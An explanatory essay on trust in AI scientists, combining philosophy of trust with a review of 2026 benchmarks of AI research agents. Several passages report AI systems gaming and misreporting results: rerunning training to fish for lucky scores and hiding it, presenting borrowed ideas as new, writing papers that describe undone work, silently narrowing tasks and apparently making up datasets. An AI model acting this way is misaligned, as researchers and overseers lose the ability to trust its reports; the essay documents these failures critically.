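# Whether AI systems can be trusted in science, and what trustworthy AI frameworks guarantee

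## What is the difference between relying on an AI system and trusting it?

AI systems now do a good deal of scientific work, including analysing data, proving theorems, writing papers and auditing papers that people wrote. There are two arguments about how everyone else should treat the results. The performance argument is that AI does better science than people, so scientists and the public should defer to it. The compliance argument is that a system that meets the published criteria for "trustworthy AI" deserves trust.

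People do make both arguments. The economics writer Noah Smith puts the premise of the performance argument in the subtitle of *A golden age of science is coming* (2026): AI can do what human researchers cannot, however many of them work together. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a system of 950 agents running on its Claude model had made its first discovery in molecular biology. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), AI companies present such systems as discoverers rather than instruments like the microscope, and some observers think this misdescribes how science works.

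The compliance argument starts from official guidance such as the European Commission's guidelines, under which a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites these guidelines and points out that such lists assume engineers can build trustworthiness into a machine.

### A laboratory picks a drug target

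Suppose a laboratory that studies heart failure wants a drug target, meaning a protein that a drug could inhibit or activate to slow the disease. Many of the thousands of proteins in the blood rise or fall with the disease without causing it, and a drug against one of those would not help patients and could harm them. The laboratory gives its data to an AI system, which nominates four proteins, but the team can pursue only one.

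An AI scientist is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools and memory that carries out research from question to paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, use a wider category that includes any system that completes at least one stage of research while choosing its own next step. The model works in a loop, splitting the goal into subtasks, searching for information, writing and running code, inspecting the output, and changing its plan when something has gone wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people still set the objective and supply the data and tools for most of these systems. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept them as co-scientists but doubt that they can make discoveries alone, partly because their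 training texts leave out the unwritten know-how and the failures of laboratory work.

How far the team should go along with the nomination depends partly on the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The importance of specifying the task and conditions is easy to underestimate. *MolLingo* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks up the established target for a disease in the published literature. The pipeline returned the correct protein, database identifier and reference for 28 of 30 diseases.

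In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task. They generated 20 artificial biobanks, each with genetic data, protein levels and health records for 54,000 invented participants, and they knew the right answers because they had written the causes of disease into each one. The proteins had labels such as PROT_0412, so published knowledge was no help. Of the nine AI models tested, the best two, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found 64% of the causal proteins on average. They scored only 40 and 35 points out of 100 overall, because the score also covered proteins wrongly nominated as causes, unsupported claims and how well each model had measured the disease. In 44 of its 60 runs, Opus 5 nominated a decoy protein that improves heart images while raising the death rate, though in 30 of those 44 it marked the protein as harmful.

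The two tests used different systems, so the gap between the results may not be due only to a difference in difficulty. Even so, a laboratory told only that its system is "reliable at finding drug targets" does not know which of the two tasks was tested.

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, as one does with an instrument. A research team relies on an AI system if it orders experiments on a protein because the system nominated it. That can be sensible even if the system is often wrong, provided the experiment is cheap and will expose a mistake. Deference goes further than reliance, because it means accepting a verdict on the basis of who or what gave it, without settling the question oneself. The team is not deferring if it tests the protein itself, but it is if it cancels the test because the system has already named the protein. In the strong form of deference,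 which philosophers call preemption, the verdict replaces the team's own reasons instead of being added to them.

### Disappointment and betrayal

The moral philosopher Annette Baier took trust to be reliance on other people's good will towards us. Her paper *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point for explaining what trust adds to reliance. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. For example, customers whose local shop has sold deliberately poisoned food may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits, even though they have lost confidence in other people's good will.

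People who trust can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on any good will towards them.

Baier also described trust as a three-place relation: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped that discretion, however kindly she meant it. An AI scientist fits much of this description. The team entrusts it with something they value (years of work, and eventually the safety of patients), and the system, unlike a thermometer, has discretion over which analyses to run and when the evidence is good enough. This is probably why people so readily talk of trusting AI. But in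 *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, Baier counted belief in the other party's good will as a component of trust, alongside belief in their competence. A test like DrugTargetWorld provides evidence only of competence. On the standard philosophical view, which Everett and colleagues summarise, AI systems have no good will.

Suppose the chosen protein turns out to do nothing. If the system made a mistake, the team is disappointed. But if a statistician on the team promised to rule out confounding (a hidden common cause that makes two things move together), skipped the work and hid the fact, she has betrayed her colleagues, and they can demand that she answer for it. The company that built the system can betray them too, for instance by concealing a fault it knew about. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, therefore want scientists to speak of relying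 on models and of trusting people and organisations, so that it is clear who is responsible.

Some philosophers accept a less demanding notion of trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, orders accounts of trust from thin to thick. At the thin end, trust is a kind of reliance. For Philip Nickel, trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, so machines can be trusted. C. Thi Nguyen allows a form of trust that consists in no longer questioning something, so a climber can trust a rope. On Karen Jones's thicker account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. Baier's account, which emphasizes good will and feeling, is at the thick end.

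Katherine Hawley's account of trust is harder to classify. She argues that passengers trust a pilot when they believe the pilot has a commitment to fly them safely and they rely on the pilot to keep it. The pilot need not care about them personally. Bruynseels and colleagues call this account "thin", but it still requires someone who can make a commitment, so "thin" does not mean quite the same thing in every paper.

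For science, the most useful definition lies in this middle ground. Trust is reliance on an agent whom others can hold responsible, and who can therefore betray as well as disappoint. Colleagues need not like each other to trust each other in this sense. The choice of definition matters for the compliance argument. On a thin account, the argument depends on evidence that the criteria pick out systems worth relying on. On a thick account, a machine cannot be trustworthy however good the evidence is, which is why some philosophers call "trustworthy AI" a category mistake.

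How people feel about AI systems is a separate question. Everett and colleagues cite research in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". They also distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, since people may distrust a system that is safe and accurate, or trust one that is neither.

### Nobody can check everything

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), shows why scientists can't believe only what they have checked for themselves. Its example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, which meant measuring some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for, and many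 would not have known how their co-authors had arrived at a given number in the paper. This was not due to carelessness, since no single person could have done the experiment, and the results would have been obsolete long before anyone who tried had finished.

In Hardwig's account of such cases, A has evidence for a claim and B does not, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B can then rationally believe the claim, even if B could never have gathered or understood A's evidence. The chain can include many people, but it must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig concluded that non-experts should usually not make up their own minds on questions that experts have studied, because their judgement will be worse without the experts' training and inquiry.

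This strongly supports the performance argument. If competence earns deference, an AI system that is more competent than the people around it seems to have earned theirs. But Hardwig allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such doubts about motive matter more for laypeople than for fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Baier's distinction concerns doubts of this kind. Koskinen reports that most philosophers who have followed Hardwig think scientists have to trust one another and not merely rely on one another, because nobody can double-check everything a colleague does and a dishonest colleague could exploit that.

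The physicists did not understand much of one another's work, but for each number, somebody in the collaboration could presumably say where it came from. With AI there may be no such person. A process is epistemically opaque when its users cannot fully follow or check its steps. Most writers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could not know them all. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. He concluded that an increasing number of fields now have "superior, non-human,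 epistemic authorities", which is close to the premise of the performance argument.

Both sorts of opacity occur in the laboratory. The team leader may not have read the code that the system wrote to analyse the proteins, but she could, because Margolis and colleagues kept a record of every program their agents ran. Nobody can follow in full the computation inside the language model that led it to produce this code rather than some other code. Some opacity is also the developers' choice. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that the developers of 83% had released code, while those of only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

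Relying on an opaque AI system can be reasonable, since researchers use many instruments whose workings they could not explain. But opacity leaves open who can vouch for the result, and Koskinen argues that philosophers have no satisfactory answer for science that depends on AI.

### Accuracy, acceptance and authority over others

A committee at the laboratory's institute decides which projects get money. Researchers whose preferred protein loses the vote generally accept the result, even when they are sure the committee was wrong, because the institute gave it the job and it has to hear objections and defend its reasons. The committee has legitimacy, which means that others have reason to accept its decisions beyond the chance that they are correct. The system would not gain legitimacy just by becoming better than every human team at picking targets. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is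 Better at It* (Mohseni, 2026) offers a framework meant to hold even if AI outperforms human researchers, and it still leaves judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean with accountable people.

So someone who asks whether to trust the system may be asking any of three questions, and defenders of the performance argument tend to switch from one to another without saying so.

Is the system accurate? Tests answer this, one kind of task at a time, and the answer does not depend on who is asking.

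Whether it is rational for a particular person to accept an AI system's verdict depends on what that person knows and stands to lose. If the maker keeps the test results secret, an outsider has little reason to accept a verdict even from a very accurate system. A biologist whose own experiments contradict the verdict has a reason to hesitate that her finance director lacks. A person can also reasonably accept a verdict that turns out to be wrong.

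The team leader may have excellent reasons for accepting the system's nomination, but those reasons don't oblige a rival laboratory to drop its own candidate or a patient to volunteer for the trial. A drug regulator, however, can require the company to run that trial before it licenses the drug, even if every accurate system has nominated the same target.

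## Do AI systems now produce better scientific work than people?

AI systems now beat nearly everyone at some kinds of scientific work. But in tests of open-ended research, which requires deciding what to try and when a result is good enough, they mostly fall short of the standard that working scientists set. The argument for trusting AI systems because they perform well only works if their success at those other kinds of work carries over to open-ended research.

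### Where AI is ahead

The clearest successes are in mathematics. By July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are that many results in computer science had relied on. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with AI, followed in November. OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test. Mathematicians had worked on some of these open problems for decades, and a computer can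 check many of the new proofs step by step, so it is hard to dispute that AI did better.

In medicine, the best evidence is a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) also reports results for more typical emergency cases, where the system was right 80% of the time, against 47% for physicians.

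The physicians in the study were generalists who worked alone with reference materials. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), points out that cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, and Microsoft compared its system with neither. Much of the improvement also came from stronger underlying models rather than from Microsoft's way of coordinating them. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is still to come. The gap of 83 to 36 is still impressive, but Microsoft could mark the answers against an expected diagnosis for each case, while researchers working on a new question have no known answer to check against.

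AI companies also say that their models do AI research. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. (Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a general model behaves.) According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach, and that people make under 10% of the decisions about direction. Outsiders can't easily assess these claims. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the new models does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

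### A research question without an answer key

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research whose results cannot be marked automatically. They found two teams that had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, then asked members of the original teams to review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. In this method, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent cannot look up the answer because the papers are not yet online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

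One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other required a method for detecting when the tables of data given to a model have drifted from the kind the model can handle. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing credit, and open web access.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper got a 2 and the data-drift paper a 1. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.

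The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and compiled finished papers. People helped only with logistics such as credentials and one software bug. Before seeing any results, 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early ideas.

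Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five ways the research then went wrong. The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires, and tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They were uncreative when an idea failed. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

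Both agents were also bad at backtracking. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, even though their own AI reviewer accepted none of their drafts. They judged their resources poorly and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They also drifted from their instructions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

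To test whether the choice of model or software had caused the poor result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to work with, but it also made no new contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving almost nothing for larger experiments or writing.

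Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have judged a different approach more harshly. Some of the core team are known, by their own account, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the criticisms were specific, the repeat reproduced most of the problems, and the agents' own AI reviewers also criticized the papers. This is good evidence that these agents failed on these questions, but a much weaker guide to research in general or to newer models.

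### Rediscovering a method that people had found

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked models to invent a new post-training technique and compared the gains with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each worked without an internet connection and had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for training.

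On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO had brought. But it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, Epoch put the figure at 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. The logs show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both also presented borrowed ideas as new. The write-ups would have misled trusting readers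 about what the methods did, and somebody had to check every result.

This fault is worse than any in the shadow evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the data contradicted. The difference may be due to the task, since Epoch's models were asked to raise a number, while the agents writing papers had to satisfy a reviewer.

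Newer models came out before Epoch had finished. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but SDPO was probably in its training data. It searched the code for the method's name and then built on part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Neither model fully solved the task, even though for them it was closer to implementing a known method than to inventing a new one.

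This comparison favors humans, though, because SDPO is a method that worked well enough to publish. Epoch did not give a typical researcher 3,000 hours of computing and ask for a new method, and most who tried would probably not have matched SDPO either. The test shows that the models did worse than one successful piece of human research, but not that they are worse than most researchers.

### What the later tests found

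*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) covered more fields. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in areas such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. For each follow-up, they set out the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents, which could read these conditions before they started, then wrote 15 papers each.

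None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. Only three agents wrote papers that passed this check: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work leniently and reduced the scope of their tasks without saying so.

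GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its 11 passes deserve some suspicion. Bias in its own favour is a less likely explanation for the overall result, because it failed all of its own papers. However, a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and many published papers might also fail by that standard.

The tests closest to everyday research work also show partial success. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the regular jobs of Epoch's staff, including planning research projects and designing charts. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A careful supervisor would catch this mistake,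 but not from the conclusion alone.

A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the standard for employees. In another November test, described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models had 12 hours each to work on machine-learning research problems, and all fell below the target.

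Other recent results are more favourable to AI. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, leaves the agent to work out what form the answer should take, which scientists often assume in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 invented worlds and Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Greater budget use did not explain the lead, since two weaker agents used nearly as much of their budgets as Astra and solved about a third as many worlds. When the best two agents tried the same worlds again, the outcome matched the first attempt 78% of the time, so even a very capable system can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

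The best evidence that agents can do open-ended research comes from *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). The paper's system, Station, puts six agents in a small simulated research community, where they choose their own lines of inquiry, run experiments, and publish papers for one another to read. A supervising agent holds them to their proposed research plans, and each agent must periodically pause to consider whether a human expert would find its work important.

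Du and Chung took three recent machine-learning papers and split the findings of each into ten to twelve parts. They gave the agents the question and the experimental set-up, but not the findings. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent system from OpenAI and 14.4% to 20.6% for AI Scientist-v2, an earlier system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In two further projects with no paper to rediscover, some of the agents' findings closely matched ones that human researchers published after the models' training data ended.

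Station's developers ran this test and supplied the questions, the trained models and the tools. Some of the findings may also have been in the models' training data, as one of the three papers dates from 2025. But the rival systems ran on the same models and recovered far less, so exposure to the findings in training can't alone explain Station's lead. Station did worst, at 41.9%, on the task that left the most for the agents to decide. The agents had to train their own networks for that task, and they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of investigating how it worked.

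### Why an accepted paper proves little

Developers sometimes cite a different kind of evidence, AI-written papers that human reviewers have accepted. The best-known example is AI Scientist-v2, whose developers sent three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Reviewers did not know which submissions came from an AI. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of four papers by another system, Carl, though people had helped with them to varying degrees.

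Kirgis and colleagues explain why this shows less than it seems to. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can produce many, submit the promising ones and announce only the successes. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, a typical run by Claude Opus 5.5 took a little over two hours and cost about $25. One acceptance out of three attempts is a much better record than one out of three hundred. To its credit, Sakana disclosed how many papers it submitted, but that number leaves out any it had discarded beforehand. Reviewers are also inconsistent, since about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

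In 2026 Lu and colleagues published a paper on this line of work in *Nature*. Bisht and colleagues list it among the claims to have automated discovery from end to end. Publication in *Nature* is a much greater distinction than acceptance at a workshop, but the journal's reviewers judged the developers' account of their AI system. Their approval does not extend to each paper the system produces, or show how often unreported attempts failed.

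Reviewers can also miss serious faults. The computer scientist Nihar Shah and his colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 a dataset with deliberately added errors that made perfect accuracy impossible. According to Undark, the system sometimes reported accuracy of 95% or even 100%. It seems to have made up its own datasets and then reported using the original. Someone reading only the finished paper could not have detected this, so Shah wants journals and conferences to inspect the logs and code behind AI-generated papers.

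### How quickly a system learns that it is wrong

Bisht and colleagues argue that AI systems do much better in mathematics than elsewhere because they get faster and more complete feedback on their mistakes. A program that checks proofs either accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. In the search for a better battery material, a computer simulation takes hours and only estimates whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and experts must then interpret the measurements before they count as evidence.

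So they do not dispute that AI can make discoveries alone in mathematics. Their claim is about the natural sciences, and they identify four obstacles there:

- People still choose the problems, and AI draws them towards problems that are easy to measure. A system can search for a material that conducts ions well, but somebody has to decide whether conductivity is what is holding batteries back.
- Published papers leave out failures and practical know-how. In one earlier study, a model trained on failed attempts to make crystals chose better conditions for new ones than experienced chemists did.
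- Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, which pushes the models towards familiar ideas.
- Most tests reward a single correct prediction. They do not show whether a system can keep an investigation going, or change its mind when an experiment in the laboratory goes against it.

GNoME, an AI system for predicting new crystals, proposed 2.2 million structures, but independent experimenters had made only 736 of them by the time the results were published. Two materials scientists examined the proposals for novelty, practicality and usefulness, and found that the vast majority lacked at least one of these qualities.

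The idea about error signals fits the broad pattern well. It explains the mathematical results and, up to a point, the Microsoft result, since Microsoft could check each diagnosis against the expected one. But it does not explain everything, because agents did badly in both Epoch's test and the shadow evaluation even though machine-learning experiments give results within hours. In Epoch's test the signal was fast but incomplete, because a higher score could come from either the method or luck. In the shadow evaluation, the agents had useful criticism from AI reviewers and did not act on it, so a good error signal helps only if the system can respond to it sensibly.

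Bisht and colleagues also say that better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and division of labour) will not remove the obstacles. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the underlying model mattered far more to success than the scaffold. Du and Chung's result seriously challenges this. With the same models and about the same time for experiments, Station recovered at least three times as many findings as its rivals. When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the periodic self-assessment, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Scaffolding clearly can help, at least in research done entirely on a computer. Whether it would also help with battery materials is still unknown, because Station has no laboratory.

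### Twelve models with much the same ideas

Bisht and colleagues tested their worry about familiar ideas on 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, using 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology. In one task, each model read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models ought to agree. In the other, each model read the whole paper and proposed new hypotheses that would extend it, so good answers could differ widely.

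Each model answered ten times per paper and task. Bisht and colleagues turned the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar they were on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. For the new hypotheses in materials science, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and answers from different companies' models were almost as similar, at 0.64. In biology the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

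They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of answers contained. Ten materials-science hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, and taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised that only to 3.6. In biology, the same change raised it from 2.6 to 3.1.

These results suggest that if a laboratory asks several AI systems about a drug target and they agree it is a good one, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the systems tend to produce the same ideas anyway. Human scientists have fashions and blind spots too, but Bisht and colleagues reply that AI should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals criticise one another and try to repeat each other's experiments. Adding more models won't provide much of that criticism if they closely resemble one another.

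The experiment doesn't show whether human scientists reading the same papers would have come up with a wider range of ideas, or why the models' hypotheses were similar. Training on human preferences might make models alike, but so might learning from much the same literature. Hypotheses can also be good even when they are similar.

### Can there be science without people?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to compare AI with human scientists. Buccella (2026), in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, argues this for two main reasons, one of which is that AI models don't learn directly from the world and depend on data that people have collected and organised. AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed a large body of human knowledge about proteins. In her view, it produces no new knowledge on its own and only makes it easier to analyse the knowledge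 people already have.

Her other reason is that science is a social practice. Scientists create knowledge by arguing with each other under shared standards, and those standards reflect human values and purposes. She says that if machines did all of it, the result would be a caricature of science. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar argument in his interview with Undark. He said that a model that predicts the best answer captures only a small part of a much larger human practice.

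AI systems' dependence on earlier human work does not show that they cannot discover anything. Human scientists also rely on what earlier generations collected and wrote down, and they still make discoveries. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was new knowledge, even though the model was trained on human textbooks, because nobody had known that the conjecture was false.

Buccella's argument from social practice is harder to dismiss, but it is about where science gets its authority, not the quality of the work. An AI system could produce better results than any human team and still not take part in the practice she describes, so no test score could refute her conclusion.

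For now, the people who build AI scientists often give humans a large role. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, ran an automated research system in more than ten fields, through thousands of rounds of experiments and checks, with no code written by people. They summarize the result as "machines scale, humans steer". The system does not decide which results matter, and a person can stop any piece of work.

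In the tests of open-ended research described here, people also chose the overall question. Station's agents had more freedom than most within the question they were given, but Du and Chung report as a serious limitation that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting or unpromising. Calling this a limitation assumes that human researchers are the right judges of what is interesting, and Buccella would say that they are the only possible judges.

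## Does a correct answer show that the system followed the evidence?

Many tests of AI in science compare a system's answer with a known one. A match shows that the answer is right, but the system may have reached it without using the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give an example from their own experiments.

An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 received a file of gene activity in individual cells from human hamstring tendon. It had to choose which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The expected answer was PECAM1, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the file. The agent reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

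The guess was reasonable, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types and the question had no option for saying that the data were insufficient. But the score does not prove that the agent can analyse such data, since the file no longer contained the evidence for the answer.

Zhang and Li test for a property they call "evidence grounding". An answer is grounded if it changes when, and only when, the supplied evidence changes.

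### Three versions of the same data

To test for grounding, Zhang and Li first chose a reference statistic for each question, a calculation that determines which answer the data support. They pre-registered it, so they could not adjust it later to suit the results. For the tendon question, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the answer the data support.

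They then made three edited versions of each dataset:

- In the intact version, they shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers. The evidence still supports PECAM1, so the answer should stay the same.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence, here by deleting PECAM1. The agent should change its answer or state that the data cannot decide the question.
- In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, in every cell. The data now support PAX7, so the agent should answer PAX7.

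After editing, Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every file to confirm that each change had worked. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name left inside a compressed file, so they ran every version, including the original, through the same cleaning program to remove such clues. Each agent then worked on each version in a fresh session, with the same instructions and no web access.

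Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), is the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, reacts when the evidence disappears, and follows the evidence when it reverses:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(F) = c′ ]

Here a(E), a(W) and a(F) are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The expected answer is c, and the reversed data support the answer c′. The term flag(W) means the agent says the withdrawn data do not support an answer.

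All 16 runs answered the tendon question correctly with the original data. Only five switched to PAX7 after the swap, and only three of those had also reacted when PECAM1 was missing. Accuracy on this question is therefore 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or about 19%.

The intact version is a check that shuffling and renaming do not change answers by themselves, and it is not used in the formula. Answers on the intact and original versions agreed 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on the original data, so the changes in answers on the other versions were not just random variation.

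### Most of the accuracy did not need the data

Zhang and Li tested five models on 18 questions about single-cell data, with three runs of each. The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% when they saw only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The two GPT models had similar results.

| Model | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
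|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but they still gave the expected answer in 84% of those runs. Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after the evidence was deleted without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

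The agents might have failed to follow the evidence because they could not analyse it, or because they relied on prior knowledge instead. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li took the ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they could do the analysis. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This suggests that prior knowledge had sometimes kept the models from following the data, although the codes also removed other useful cues from the text. The coded protein names in DrugTargetWorld serve the same purpose.

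A serious objection to treating all this as a fault is that scientists should not give up well-established biology because of one odd file. In another reversed dataset, Sonnet 5 found that the gene for rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein of the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. A careful biologist might well do the same, though Zhang and Li did not test any biologists. Also, read literally, the tendon question is about which marker researchers used, and editing a file does not change that.

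I think the objection explains only part of the result. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, as with a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

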